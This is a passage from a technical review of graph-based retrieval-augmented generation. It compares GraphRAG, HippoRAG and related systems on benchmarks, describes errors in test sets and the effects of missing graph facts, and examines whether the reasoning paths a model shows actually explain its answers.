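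Order mattered most for GraphRAG's local search, which fetches low-level reports and the surroundings of the question's entities. The verdicts on global search, which uses high-level reports, were more stable. The judge preferred GraphRAG for diversity, as in Edge and colleagues' experiment, but preferred plain retrieval for comprehensiveness, whereas Edge and colleagues had found GraphRAG more comprehensive. But the two experiments used different questions. Han and colleagues asked mostly about particular people or events, which suits plain retrieval, so the difference can't all be due to bias in the judge.

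Global search scored 31% to 49% lower than plain retrieval on word overlap with human-written summaries, depending on the test set. The published win rates therefore probably overstate what GraphRAG would add for people with specific questions.

### HippoRAG and Personalized PageRank

*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses the graph only to choose passages, and the language model then reads the original text. The name comes from a theory that the brain's hippocampus works as an index to memories stored elsewhere.

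One of their example questions is which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. The answer is Thomas Südhof, but perhaps no passage mentions him, Stanford and Alzheimer's together. One passage might cover where he works and another what he studies. Plain retrieval scores each passage separately and finds other Stanford scientists instead.

HippoRAG uses a language model to extract triples from every passage, and a program links phrases with very similar vectors. When a question arrives, the model picks out its named entities, such as Stanford and Alzheimer's, and a program finds the closest nodes in the graph. Personalized PageRank then spreads importance from those nodes. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes Personalized PageRank as a random walk that regularly restarts from the chosen nodes. A node's score is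 the long-run probability that the walk is at that node.

A small graph shows how this works:

```
another professor --- Stanford --- Thomas Südhof --- Alzheimer's
```

Stanford and Alzheimer's each start with 0.5. At every step, each node divides its value equally among its links. HippoRAG restarts the walk with probability 0.5, so the update is:

```
new value = 0.5 × starting value + 0.5 × sum of the shares received
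```

In the first step, Stanford sends 0.25 to each professor and Alzheimer's sends its 0.5 to Südhof. Südhof receives 0.75 in total and ends the step with 0.375. The other professor receives 0.25 and ends with 0.125. Stanford and Alzheimer's receive nothing, so each ends with only the restart share of 0.25.

In the second step, Südhof returns 0.1875 to each of his neighbours and the other professor returns 0.125 to Stanford. Stanford's new value is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3125, or about 0.406.

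| Node | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.344 | 0.311 |
| Thomas Südhof | 0 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.244 |
| Another professor | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.089 |

Südhof gets a value well above the other professor's because importance reaches him from both of the question's entities. HippoRAG scores a passage by adding up the values of its phrases, counting repeats. A passage that mentions Südhof and Stanford would score 0.600, and one that mentions Stanford and the other professor would score 0.444. The real system also gives a higher starting value to entities that occur in fewer passages.

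This calculation does not use the names of the relations, so "Südhof works at Stanford" and "Südhof once visited Stanford" would give the same scores. The method uses even less of the graph's content than the link counter that Wang and colleagues built in 2021, which learned a separate value for each type of relation.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured what share of the needed passages appeared among the first five retrieved. On 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), HippoRAG found 89.1%, compared with 68.2% for the best plain retriever. The gain on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop test, was only 2.7 points, and on HotpotQA the system did slightly worse. 2Wiki's questions are built around named entities, which suits the method. Using only the question's entities, without spreading importance through the graph, lowered the average over the three tests from 72.9% to 56.2%.

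### HippoRAG 2

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, compare the whole question with the graph's triples, because entity names alone miss much of the question's meaning. Their system, HippoRAG 2, takes the five closest triples, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. Passages are also nodes in the graph, linked to the phrases they contain. Each passage gets a small starting value based on its similarity to the question. If the language model discards all five triples, the system uses plain retrieval.

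One example question is which county includes the birthplace of Erik Hort, a soccer player. The plain retriever finds the passage on Hort but not the one on his birthplace. HippoRAG 2 keeps the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello), and the search then ranks the passage on Montebello third. That passage places the village in Rockland County.

The table gives F1, which here measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the accepted one. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, most of which can be answered from one passage.

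| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 54.9 | 47.3 | 26.1 | 42.8 |
| Plain retrieval | 61.9 | 75.3 | 45.7 | 61.5 |
| GraphRAG | 46.9 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 58.6 |
| HippoRAG | 55.3 | 63.5 | 35.1 | 71.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.3 | 75.5 | 48.6 | 71.0 |

GraphRAG scored lower on Natural Questions than the model did with no documents. Only HippoRAG 2 matched or beat plain retrieval on all four tests, and its gain was large only on 2Wiki.

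A later replication is a reason for caution about HippoRAG 2's smaller gains over plain retrieval. Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi (2026), in *SHREK*, ran the same plain retriever with the same answering model and prompt that HippoRAG 2's developers had used in a second set of runs. The retriever scored 61.8 on PopQA, a test of simple questions about entities, where the developers had reported 55.8, and 57.2 on 2Wiki, where the developers had reported 60.8. The two PopQA scores differ by six points, and HippoRAG 2's lead is larger than that only on 2Wiki.

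Syahfaril and colleagues also built SHREK, a system with no fallback, to test how well the graph works alone. It starts from the question's entities, searches the nearby links and scores chains of passages together. Its F1 averaged 48.2 over seven tests, compared with 47.8 for their plain retriever and 49.3 for the published HippoRAG 2. SHREK did better than plain retrieval on the multi-hop tests and worse on Natural Questions, where the casually worded questions often name few entities. Its filter based on relation names mainly saved time, and switching it off barely changed how many needed passages SHREK found.

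### Which questions benefit

Han and colleagues compared the designs using the same passage length and the same vectors. Llama-3.1-8B wrote every answer in the table below. The questions come from MultiHop-RAG and are about news articles. RAPTOR groups passages and summarises them in a tree, without extracting entities or relations.

| Type of question | Plain retrieval (%) | RAPTOR (%) | GraphRAG, local (%) | GraphRAG, global (%) | HippoRAG 2 (%) |
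|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 92.2 | 91.9 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Comparison | 57.6 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Order of events | 30.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 49.9 |
| Not answerable from the documents | 96.0 | 90.0 | 80.1 | 19.3 | 85.7 |
| All | 67.0 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 64.4 | 70.3 |

The graph systems improved most on questions about the order of events, but RAPTOR, which uses no knowledge graph, achieved about three quarters of that improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore come from grouping or summarising related passages rather than from links between entities.

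The fourth row covers questions that the documents don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct, grounded response is to say so. Plain retrieval led to that response 96% of the time. GraphRAG's global search led to it 19% of the time, presumably because broad reports nearly always contain something that looks relevant.

Han and colleagues found plain retrieval slightly better on questions needing a single passage, with an F1 of 64.8 on Natural Questions against 63.0 for GraphRAG's local search and 61.0 for HippoRAG 2. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), a benchmark study, similarly recommends plain retrieval for looking up separate facts and graphs for questions that connect many pieces of information. The two approaches also fail on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG's local search was right and plain retrieval wrong on 13.6% of questions, while the reverse was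 true on 11.6%. Giving the model both sets of evidence usually worked best, but it requires running both systems.

*RLM-on-KG* (Volpini and Raad, 2026), from the software company WordLift, compares ways of searching a graph that records only which names occur in which passages, with no extracted relations. A language model that chose its own route through the graph beat a fixed search rule by 3.2 points of F1 when the evidence lay in six to ten passages, and by 1.9 points when it was concentrated. But the model used about 50,000 tokens and took two to five minutes per question, while plain retrieval used about 2,000 tokens and took less than a second.

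### What the graph costs

Extracting the graph takes time and money before anyone can ask a question. Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare the MultiHop-RAG articles for plain retrieval and 5,560 seconds to prepare them for GraphRAG. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues processed 11,656 passages with several systems, GraphRAG used 115.5 million input tokens and 36.1 million output tokens, while HippoRAG 2 used 9.2 million and 3.0 million. The HippoRAG 2 extraction cost less than two dollars with GPT-4o-mini, so price is not a serious obstacle for a small collection. GraphRAG must also revise its reports when new documents arrive, whereas HippoRAG can simply add links.

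Using a better model to build the graph can improve accuracy. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers, GraphRAG's local search scored 71.2% on MultiHop-RAG with a graph built by GPT-4o-mini and 75.1% with one built by GPT-4o, compared with 65.8% for plain retrieval. However, accuracy on the unanswerable questions was lower with the GPT-4o graph, at 81.1% compared with 88.7%.

### Facts missing from the graph

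Han and colleagues found that only 65.8% of the correct answers for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions appeared as entities in graphs that GPT-4o-mini had built. On HotpotQA, a system that gave the model only triples from these graphs reached an F1 of 25.0, against 60.0 for plain retrieval. Adding the source text of the triples raised the triples system's F1 to 42.6.

Missing facts also interrupt a search. SHREK's search missed at least one needed passage for 31.6% of 500 MuSiQue questions. Syahfaril and colleagues could not tell how many of these failures came from missing triples and how many from starting at the wrong entity.

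HippoRAG's developers attributed most of its errors to the extraction of names and triples, but they found a different pattern in 100 HippoRAG 2 failures on MuSiQue. Only 2% had no phrase from the needed passages in the neighbourhood of the linked nodes. In 26%, the triples left after filtering had nothing in common with those passages. In half, the search had mostly good starting points but still ranked the wrong passages too high. Putting passages into the graph probably made the system less dependent on complete triples.

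These figures measure what is missing or what the search failed to find. They do not measure the share of extracted triples that are false, which a reader would most want to know before trusting a graph.

### Checking an answer against the documents

A false triple causes different problems in the two designs. In HippoRAG, it can lead the search to the wrong passage, but the language model and the user see the original text. If the graph wrongly recorded that Erik Hort was born in Hertfordshire, the passage about him would still give his birthplace as Montebello.

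In GraphRAG, the model answers from reports, without the original passages. If the graph records that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until NeoChip went public, the report on their community can state this as a fact, and a report on a larger community can repeat it. Nothing in the wording would distinguish it from the claims in the news item.

GraphRAG's prompts require each point in an answer to list the numbers of the reports that support it, and each report to list the numbers of its entities and relationships. Each reference can include at most five numbers, with "+more" for the rest. A reader could follow these references, but they lead first to text that a model wrote. To find the NeoChip mistake, the reader would have to go back to the original news item and notice what it left out. GraphRAG also instructs the model to include relevant general knowledge, so a statement in the answer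 may not come from any document.

A link to an original passage is easier to check, and readers can use it to see whether the documents support an answer. As with triples in a prompt, though, the link doesn't establish that the model took its answer from that passage.

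## How much accuracy the graph adds, re-examined in 2025 and 2026

Most of the gains described so far rest on the assumptions that the accepted answers in the test sets are right and that the graph contains the facts each question needs. In 2025 and 2026 several groups checked both assumptions and repeated the comparison with newer language models. These models contain much more knowledge than those of 2021 or 2023, so a graph has less to add.

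### Errors in the test sets

In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 public test sets and judged 57% of them correct on average. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of GreaseLM.) The table shows six of the sets.

| Test set | Pairs checked | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0 |
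| CWQ | 300 | 49.3 |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0 |
| MetaQA (questions about films) | 60 | 20.0 |
| KQA Pro | 60 | 66.7 |
| FreebaseQA (trivia questions) | 60 | 98.7 |

These samples are small, so the WebQSP figure could be off by about ten points in either direction, and the figures from 60 pairs by about twelve. The percentages also seem to combine wrong answers with badly written questions, which affect a comparison differently. The next table gives an example of each fault.

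| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" (WebQSP) | The accepted answer is 2005, which is not a place |
| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" (WebQSP) | The accepted answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete answer | A request for an American actress known for a film she starred in (Dynamic-KGQA) | Only Lindsay Lohan counts, though Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie also fit |
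| Ambiguous question | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" (WebQSP) | Several athletes and fictional characters have this name |
| Subjective question | "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" (WebQSP) | No fact answers it |
| Question too easy | Most of FreebaseQA | A good language model needs no graph |

FreebaseQA's reference answers are almost all correct, but GPT-4o scored 90.39% on the benchmark by exact match without a graph. Even a perfect graph could therefore add less than ten points.

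Scoring causes further errors. Exact matching rejects a right answer if its wording differs from the accepted one. For "What is the Australian dollar called?", the accepted answer is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. Many scores published as Hits@1, including RoG's and GNN-RAG's, are too lenient instead, because they count a response as correct if the accepted answer occurs anywhere in it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, point out that this rule would count "not Barack Obama" as correct when the accepted answer is "Barack Obama".

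### How the errors affect comparisons

Faulty questions in WebQSP and CWQ tend to favor systems that search Freebase, because the accepted answers came from Freebase and these systems often reproduce its mistakes. Asked for the president of Peru, such a system finds Humala and scores a point, while a language model that names the current president scores nothing. Think-on-Graph's outdated name for the Philadelphia Phillies' stadium counted as correct for the same reason.

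A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Let 52% of the questions be sound, and let a graph system and a plain language model both answer 90% of those correctly. On the faulty 48%, the graph system matches the accepted answer 80% of the time and the plain model 30% of the time:

```
graph system:  0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 0.852
plain model:   0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.612
```

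In the published table, the graph would appear to add 24 points, although the two systems do equally well on every question with a proper answer. Nobody has published the real figures for the faulty questions. But GCR returns an accepted answer for about 92% of WebQSP questions, so if the sample of 100 is representative, at least 40% of all its answers match the answer key on questions that Zhang and colleagues faulted. Some of those matches are legitimate, since an incomplete list of answers can still include a right one.

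The graph that goes with a test set can also limit a system's score. Many systems read only a smaller graph that RoG's developers extracted from Freebase for each question. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) reports that for 683 of the 3,531 CWQ test questions, or 19.3%, this graph reaches none of the accepted answers. A system that took its answers only from these graphs could not score above 80.7%. Any points beyond that have to come from the model's parametric knowledge or from lenient scoring.

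### A replacement test set

Zhang and colleagues built a new test set, KGQAGen-10k, from a recent copy of Wikidata. Their program starts from the subject of an important Wikipedia article, such as the Nobel Prize, and samples about 15 of its neighbours in the graph. GPT-4.1 then judges whether these facts could support a clear question of at least two hops. If not, it picks entities to explore, and the program adds some of their neighbours. Once there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answer, the few triples that justify it, and a SPARQL query.

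The program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question only if the result matches the written answer. When they differ, a smaller model may revise the query up to three times. Of 15,451 generated questions, 10,787 passed this check. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found 289 (96.3%) correct.

The table gives accuracy on the 1,079 test questions. In the lenient column, GPT-4o-mini checks whether an answer that fails the exact match means the same thing as the reference answer. Plan-on-Graph, a method related to Think-on-Graph, splits the question into parts and corrects its own search.

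| System | Exact match (%) | Lenient match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no graph | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| RoG, with Llama-2-7B | 20.1 | 27.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, given the justifying triples | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o, no graph | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1, no graph | 47.4 | 57.0 |
| GCR, with GPT-4o | 49.4 | 59.0 |
| Think-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 49.7 | 59.9 |
| Plan-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, given the justifying triples | 82.5 | 84.9 |

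Under lenient scoring, the graph systems added five or six points to GPT-4o's score, and just switching to GPT-4.1 gives about half that gain. Exact matching did not favour the graph systems here, since lenient scoring raised the score of GPT-4o alone by almost as much as it raised theirs.

The graph nevertheless contains the answers. GPT-4o gained 31 points when it received the triples that justify each answer, so the systems mostly failed at finding the right facts. That gain is an upper limit that no real search would reach, because the triples are the minimum needed for the answer and contain almost nothing to confuse the model. Later systems such as UltRAG got closer to it.

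In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same test set to check whether an elaborate system uses the right facts better than a plain model does. They gave every system the local graph that comes with each question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, reached an F1 of 85.3 when it read the triples as text. Using the same model, Think-on-Graph scored 79.5 and Plan-on-Graph 79.9. Step-by-step search is designed for graphs too large to read, so it had little benefit here, and the extra steps gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

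### Deleting facts from the graph

The standard tests also include only questions that the graph can answer, because their makers discarded the others. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on WebQSP and CWQ after deleting facts from Freebase. The systems were RoG, Think-on-Graph with Llama-2-70B, and G-Retriever, which extracts a small connected subgraph and passes it to the language model partly as vectors.

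They deleted facts in two ways. In the first, they removed 5%, 10% or 20% of all triples at random. In the second, they found the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer, picked one, and deleted a single triple from it. The table shows the average share of each question's accepted answers that appeared in the output.

| System and test set | Full graph (%) | 20% of triples deleted (%) | One path broken (%) | No graph (%) |
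|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| RoG, CWQ | 57.5 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 |
| Think-on-Graph, WebQSP | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| Think-on-Graph, CWQ | 48.9 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.4 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 14.9 |

Deleting one well-chosen triple per question lowered RoG's score on WebQSP by 11.3 points, which is 43% of what the graph had added. Think-on-Graph had gained less from the graph on WebQSP, and it lost 62% of that gain. Every system still did better with a damaged graph than with no graph.

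Some of the losses are failures of reasoning. After the researchers deleted the triple giving Justin Bieber's nationality, the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada. When asked which country he was born in, RoG answered London and G-Retriever answered Ontario. A large language model has surely seen in training that Bieber is Canadian, so the retrieved facts seem to have kept the models from giving an answer they could have given without them.

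Other losses are unavoidable, because nothing left in the graph implies the deleted fact. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. Their follow-up, *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, addresses this with a test set called BRINK, whose questions ask for deleted facts that other facts still imply. A program called AMIE3 first searches the graph for regularities such as this one:

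```
X has parent Z  and  Z has child Y   →   X has sibling Y
```

The researchers then deleted facts on the right-hand side of such rules, kept the facts on the left, and had GPT-4 write questions about the deleted ones. They also replaced entity names with random numbers, as in "Who is 139's brother?", so that a model could not answer from memory.

All six systems tested found the deleted answers much less often than when the graph was complete. The drop was smaller for systems that train on the graph's questions, such as RoG and GNN-RAG, than for those that rely on prompting alone. In roughly 70% of the failures, the system had not retrieved the facts that implied the answer. In the rest, it had retrieved them but still answered wrongly. For example, when asked for Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved the triple linking him to his wife, Penelope Wilton, but answered "Marriage".

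The test is harder than it looks because AMIE3's rules hold only some of the time. The researchers accepted rules that were right in as few as 30% of cases. One of their examples infers that 205 is the brother of 139 because 139 is the father of 14 and 205 is the uncle of 14. But 205 could instead be the mother's brother, so a careful system could reasonably decline to draw that conclusion. GPT-4o answered at least 90% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave it both the facts and the rule, which shows that the questions can be answered once the right rule is known.

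BRINK gives some direct evidence that models rely on parametric knowledge. Scores rose markedly when the researchers restored the entities' names, while Freebase's official codes worked no better than random numbers. They concluded that the models depend heavily on memorised knowledge. But names also tell a model that one entity is a film and another a currency, which helps it read the triples. The results for Generate-on-Graph are clearer, because that system is designed to fill gaps in the graph from the language model's memory. On the family-relations questions, it gave at least one accepted answer about as often when facts were deleted as when they weren't (58% against 60%). But among those successes, the share that included the answer whose fact was deleted fell from 96% to 28%.

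Which facts are missing from the graph affects accuracy more than how many are missing. Wang and colleagues removed about 30% of the triples supplied with each KGQAGen-10k question and compared several ways of choosing them. Removing the triples nearest the answer lowered F1 by 10 to 21 points, depending on the system, while random removal lowered it by 2 to 12. Removing triples around the question's entity, away from the answer, did little harm to most systems and improved some. NSM, an older trained network, gained 24 points, presumably because it had fewer wrong candidates to choose from. Removing triples near the answer did the most harm when the question had several answers or came with a small graph.

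All of these deletions are artificial. In *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that random deletion does not resemble the irregular gaps in real graphs, so they built a test set from real updates to recorded knowledge.

### Newer models with and without a graph

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, report some of the newest scores on WebQSP and CWQ. Their system, XoG, searches step by step like Think-on-Graph but can also propose links the graph lacks. It first counts which relations usually go with each type of entity, so a person with no recorded spouse may still get "spouse" as a candidate relation. A standard link-prediction method then ranks the entities most likely to be at the other end of the link, and the language model chooses among them.

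The table shows the share of questions for which each system predicted an accepted answer. To make the incomplete graph, the researchers deleted 40% of the triples on the paths to the answers, along with any other links between the same pairs of entities. None of these systems was trained on the test sets' questions.

| Model and test set | No graph (%) | Think-on-Graph, full graph (%) | Think-on-Graph, incomplete (%) | XoG, full graph (%) | XoG, incomplete (%) |
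|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, WebQSP | 76.4 | 80.3 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4, CWQ | 55.5 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 72.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

On CWQ, Think-on-Graph added 15.5 points to GPT-4 but only 4.0 to GPT-5.5. With the incomplete graph, it added nothing to GPT-5.5 on either test. XoG kept a lead in every row, though the lead was only 1.9 points for GPT-5.5 on CWQ. Claude Opus 4.8 still gained a good deal on CWQ, so newer models do not always benefit less from the graph.

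The baseline is a weak point in all such comparisons. Sun and colleagues' 2023 scores for GPT-4 without a graph are about nine points below the figures here, perhaps because of differences in the prompt, the model version or the scoring. This gap is larger than most of the gains in the GPT-5.5 rows, and comparing a 2026 graph system with the 2023 baseline would roughly double the apparent benefit.

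The scores without a graph also may not measure general knowledge, because CWQ and WebQSP have been public for years and models may have seen their questions and answers in training. El Khatib and Difallah acknowledge that the scores cannot show whether this happened. They argue that memory cannot explain XoG's results because the models do worse without the graph. That is a reasonable argument about the gain, but it does not show where the rest of the score comes from.

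The links XoG recovers make its answers harder to check, because they are estimates from patterns in the graph that no source may state. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore scores filled-in links separately on whether they match the deleted fact and whether a source passage supports them.

### A clinical test of known and unknown facts

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, kept the search method fixed and varied whether the models could already know the facts. They use samyama.ai addresses and tested that company's graph database, so they had an interest in a good result, but their main finding on public data went against that interest.

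The first experiment used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, and 150 to 200 questions from MedQA-USMLE. In the simpler of two methods, a program fetched triples close to the question. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote queries, ran them and corrected failed ones for up to two rounds. The answering models ranged from weak to strong.

For the second experiment they invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, put them in a graph, and wrote 150 four-option questions about them. These facts could not have been in any model's training data.

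| Answering model | MedQA, no graph (%) | MedQA, fetched triples (%) | MedQA, written queries (%) | Invented facts, no graph (%) | Invented facts, written queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

On the medical exam, neither method changed accuracy by more than 3.4 points, which is within the statistical uncertainty of four to seven points. On the invented facts, every model went from guessing to near-perfect answers. A third experiment put both kinds of fact into one graph. The models already answered every question on 24 textbook treatments correctly, so the graph could not raise their accuracy there. On 80 invented facts, it raised their accuracy from between 22% and 33% to 100%.

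The contrast partly reflects the questions. Each invented question asks for a single fact that is in the graph, and a simple program with no language model also answered all of them. The exam questions describe a patient and ask for a judgement, and a list of triples may not help much with that even if the model knew less. The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest gain. Luo and colleagues reported a four-point gain for GPT-4o mini on the same exam, using GCR and a different medical graph. A test with 150 questions would probably miss a gain of that size.

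An early pilot was misleading because it used only eight questions. The graph seemed to help the weakest model by 25 points and hurt the strongest by 12.5, but this pattern vanished with 200 questions.

### Long answers and damaged graphs

The evidence is more favourable to graphs on questions that need a paragraph-length answer. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces OKGQA, a test set built from templates filled in by language models. Its questions call for descriptions, explanations, comparisons, predictions and evaluations, such as why Nixon resigned in 1974 or how the leadership styles of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates differed. The facts come from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph. For each question, the researchers took everything within two hops of its entities and used Personalized PageRank to cut an average of 7,171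 nodes to 48.

They scored the remaining nodes and links by similarity to the question, then tried three ways of choosing facts. The first took the best individual triples, and the second took the best chains of links. The third looked for the connected subgraph with the most points, subtracting some for each link to keep the subgraph small.

To measure hallucination, a language model splits each answer into single claims and checks them one by one. FActScore reports the share that Wikipedia supports, and SAFE the share that Google searches support. The results for GPT-4o were:

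| Added to the prompt | FActScore (%) | SAFE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 54.3 | 80.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Connected subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 |

The share of unsupported claims fell by nearly half on both measures. Smaller models also improved, and Llama-3.1-8B's FActScore rose from 45.1% to 65.4%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help, so the improvement came from outside information.

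The scoring somewhat favored the graph. DBpedia's contents come largely from Wikipedia, so a model that repeats its triples will usually agree with Wikipedia when FActScore checks it. The scores also measure only the claims an answer makes, so a model can score well by sticking to the triples and leaving out the harder parts of a question. Some of those parts, such as predicting which fields Tesla will enter, can't be checked against an encyclopedia. Separate ratings for comprehensiveness rose from 65.4% to 76.6% with subgraphs, which counts against the idea that the models simply wrote less. Those ratings also came from a language model, though the researchers found that they agreed well with people's ratings.

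Sui and colleagues then damaged the graphs, using four of the alterations that Raman and colleagues had devised in 2020. As the damage grew, answers based on triples and paths got steadily worse. Once half the links were damaged, these answers were less factual than those from a model that reasoned step by step with no graph. Answers based on subgraphs were less affected. When the researchers replaced relations with unlikely ones, which distorts the meaning most, triples and paths stopped helping at about 40% damage.

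They present this as good news, since a maintained graph such as Wikidata is unlikely to be half wrong. It is less reassuring for graphs that a language model has extracted from documents, because tests of those systems measured how many facts were missing, not how many were false.

The same result raises the question that Raman and colleagues asked, whether the benefit comes from the graph's links. A system that still benefits when a third of the links are false may be ignoring the false ones, or it may be benefiting from something else. For example, the names of 48 related entities could remind GPT-4o of facts it learned in training, whatever relations connect them. The published comparison does not include a control with the names alone, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

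### Questions on which a graph still helps

Private information is the clearest case. A hospital's treatment records or a company's contracts are in no model's training data, much like the invented drugs, so a model without access to them can only guess. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did not test a real private graph, but their results suggest that accuracy depends on access to the facts rather than on the graph format. They put 40 new facts into ordinary text and asked 80 questions about them. With the text in the prompt, the models scored 100%, the same as when a model first extracted the facts into a graph. The graph saved money because extracting each fact took one model call, and repeat questions then took none.

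The graph helps less reliably with recent facts than one would expect. The same researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. Without a graph, the models still chose the right drug for a condition about 84% of the time, because drug names follow conventions. A name ending in "-drostat", for example, suggests a treatment for high blood pressure. The graph consistently helped only with pivekimab sunirine, a rare blood cancer treatment whose name gives no clue to its use. Without the graph, the models got it right in one of 12 attempts.

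A head of government's name follows no such convention, so the graph should help more with a question about a new prime minister, provided it is up to date. WebQSP and CWQ cannot measure this benefit because their graph stopped changing in 2015.

The clinical paper's title goes too far in limiting the benefit of graphs to knowledge outside a model's training. Wikidata is public, and many of its facts appear on web pages that GPT-4o almost certainly saw, but GPT-4o still gained 31 points on KGQAGen-10k when it received the right triples. A model can't always recall a fact from its training data, especially a rare one. A better rule would be that a graph helps with facts the model cannot reliably recall or work out, provided the system can find them.

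The evidence is mixed on whether a graph helps more with multi-step questions. XoG improved Claude Opus 4.8 more on CWQ, where most questions combine several facts, than on WebQSP (14.8 points against 8.5), but it improved GPT-5.5 more on WebQSP (8.2 points against 6.5). Every question in KGQAGen-10k requires at least two hops, so its results cannot show whether a model failed because it did not know one of the facts or because it could not combine them. The experiments with supplied triples suggest that missing facts are the larger problem, since even a model with 7 billion parameters answered most of the questions once it had the facts.

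## Whether the path a model shows is the reason for its answer, 2024–2026

Supplying the right triples clearly changes many answers, but an average gain in accuracy does not show whether the path displayed with a given answer is the reason for it. Since 2024, several groups have tried to find out, some by checking the paths and others by altering the graph to see whether the answers change.

### Three properties of a path

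A path exists if all its triples are in the graph and connect to one another. It supports the answer if those triples, assuming they are true, show that the answer is right. It causes the answer if changing the path would have changed the model's answer. A path can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two. The table gives made-up examples for the question "Who is the prime minister of the country whose capital is Canberra?"

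| What happened | Exists | Supports | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote Canberra → capital of → Australia → head of government → Albanese and took its answer from that, but the graph has no "head of government" relation | no | yes | yes |
| The model followed Canberra → capital of → Australia → head of state → Charles III and answered "Charles III" | yes | no | yes |
| The system displayed Canberra → capital of → Australia → prime minister → Albanese, but the model took the name from memory | yes | yes | no |

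Researchers have used "faithful" for different properties. Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it exists in the knowledge graph, while Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A program can check that a path exists by looking up each triple in the graph. Judging whether the path supports the answer requires interpreting the question, and finding out whether the path led the model to its answer requires an experiment.

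### Chains of thought checked against Freebase

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, gave six language models multi-hop questions from CWQ and GrailQA. The models saw no graph. They wrote out their reasoning in a fixed format, and a program searched Freebase for the triple closest to each step:

```
step score = ( similarity of step and triple
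             + match of the triple's subject
             + match of the triple's object ) / 3
```

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and a step that scores below 0.7 counts as a factual error. The reasoning counts as faithful if every step passes, each step starts where the previous one ended, and the chain ends at an accepted answer. In the terms used here, the test covers existence and, roughly, support.

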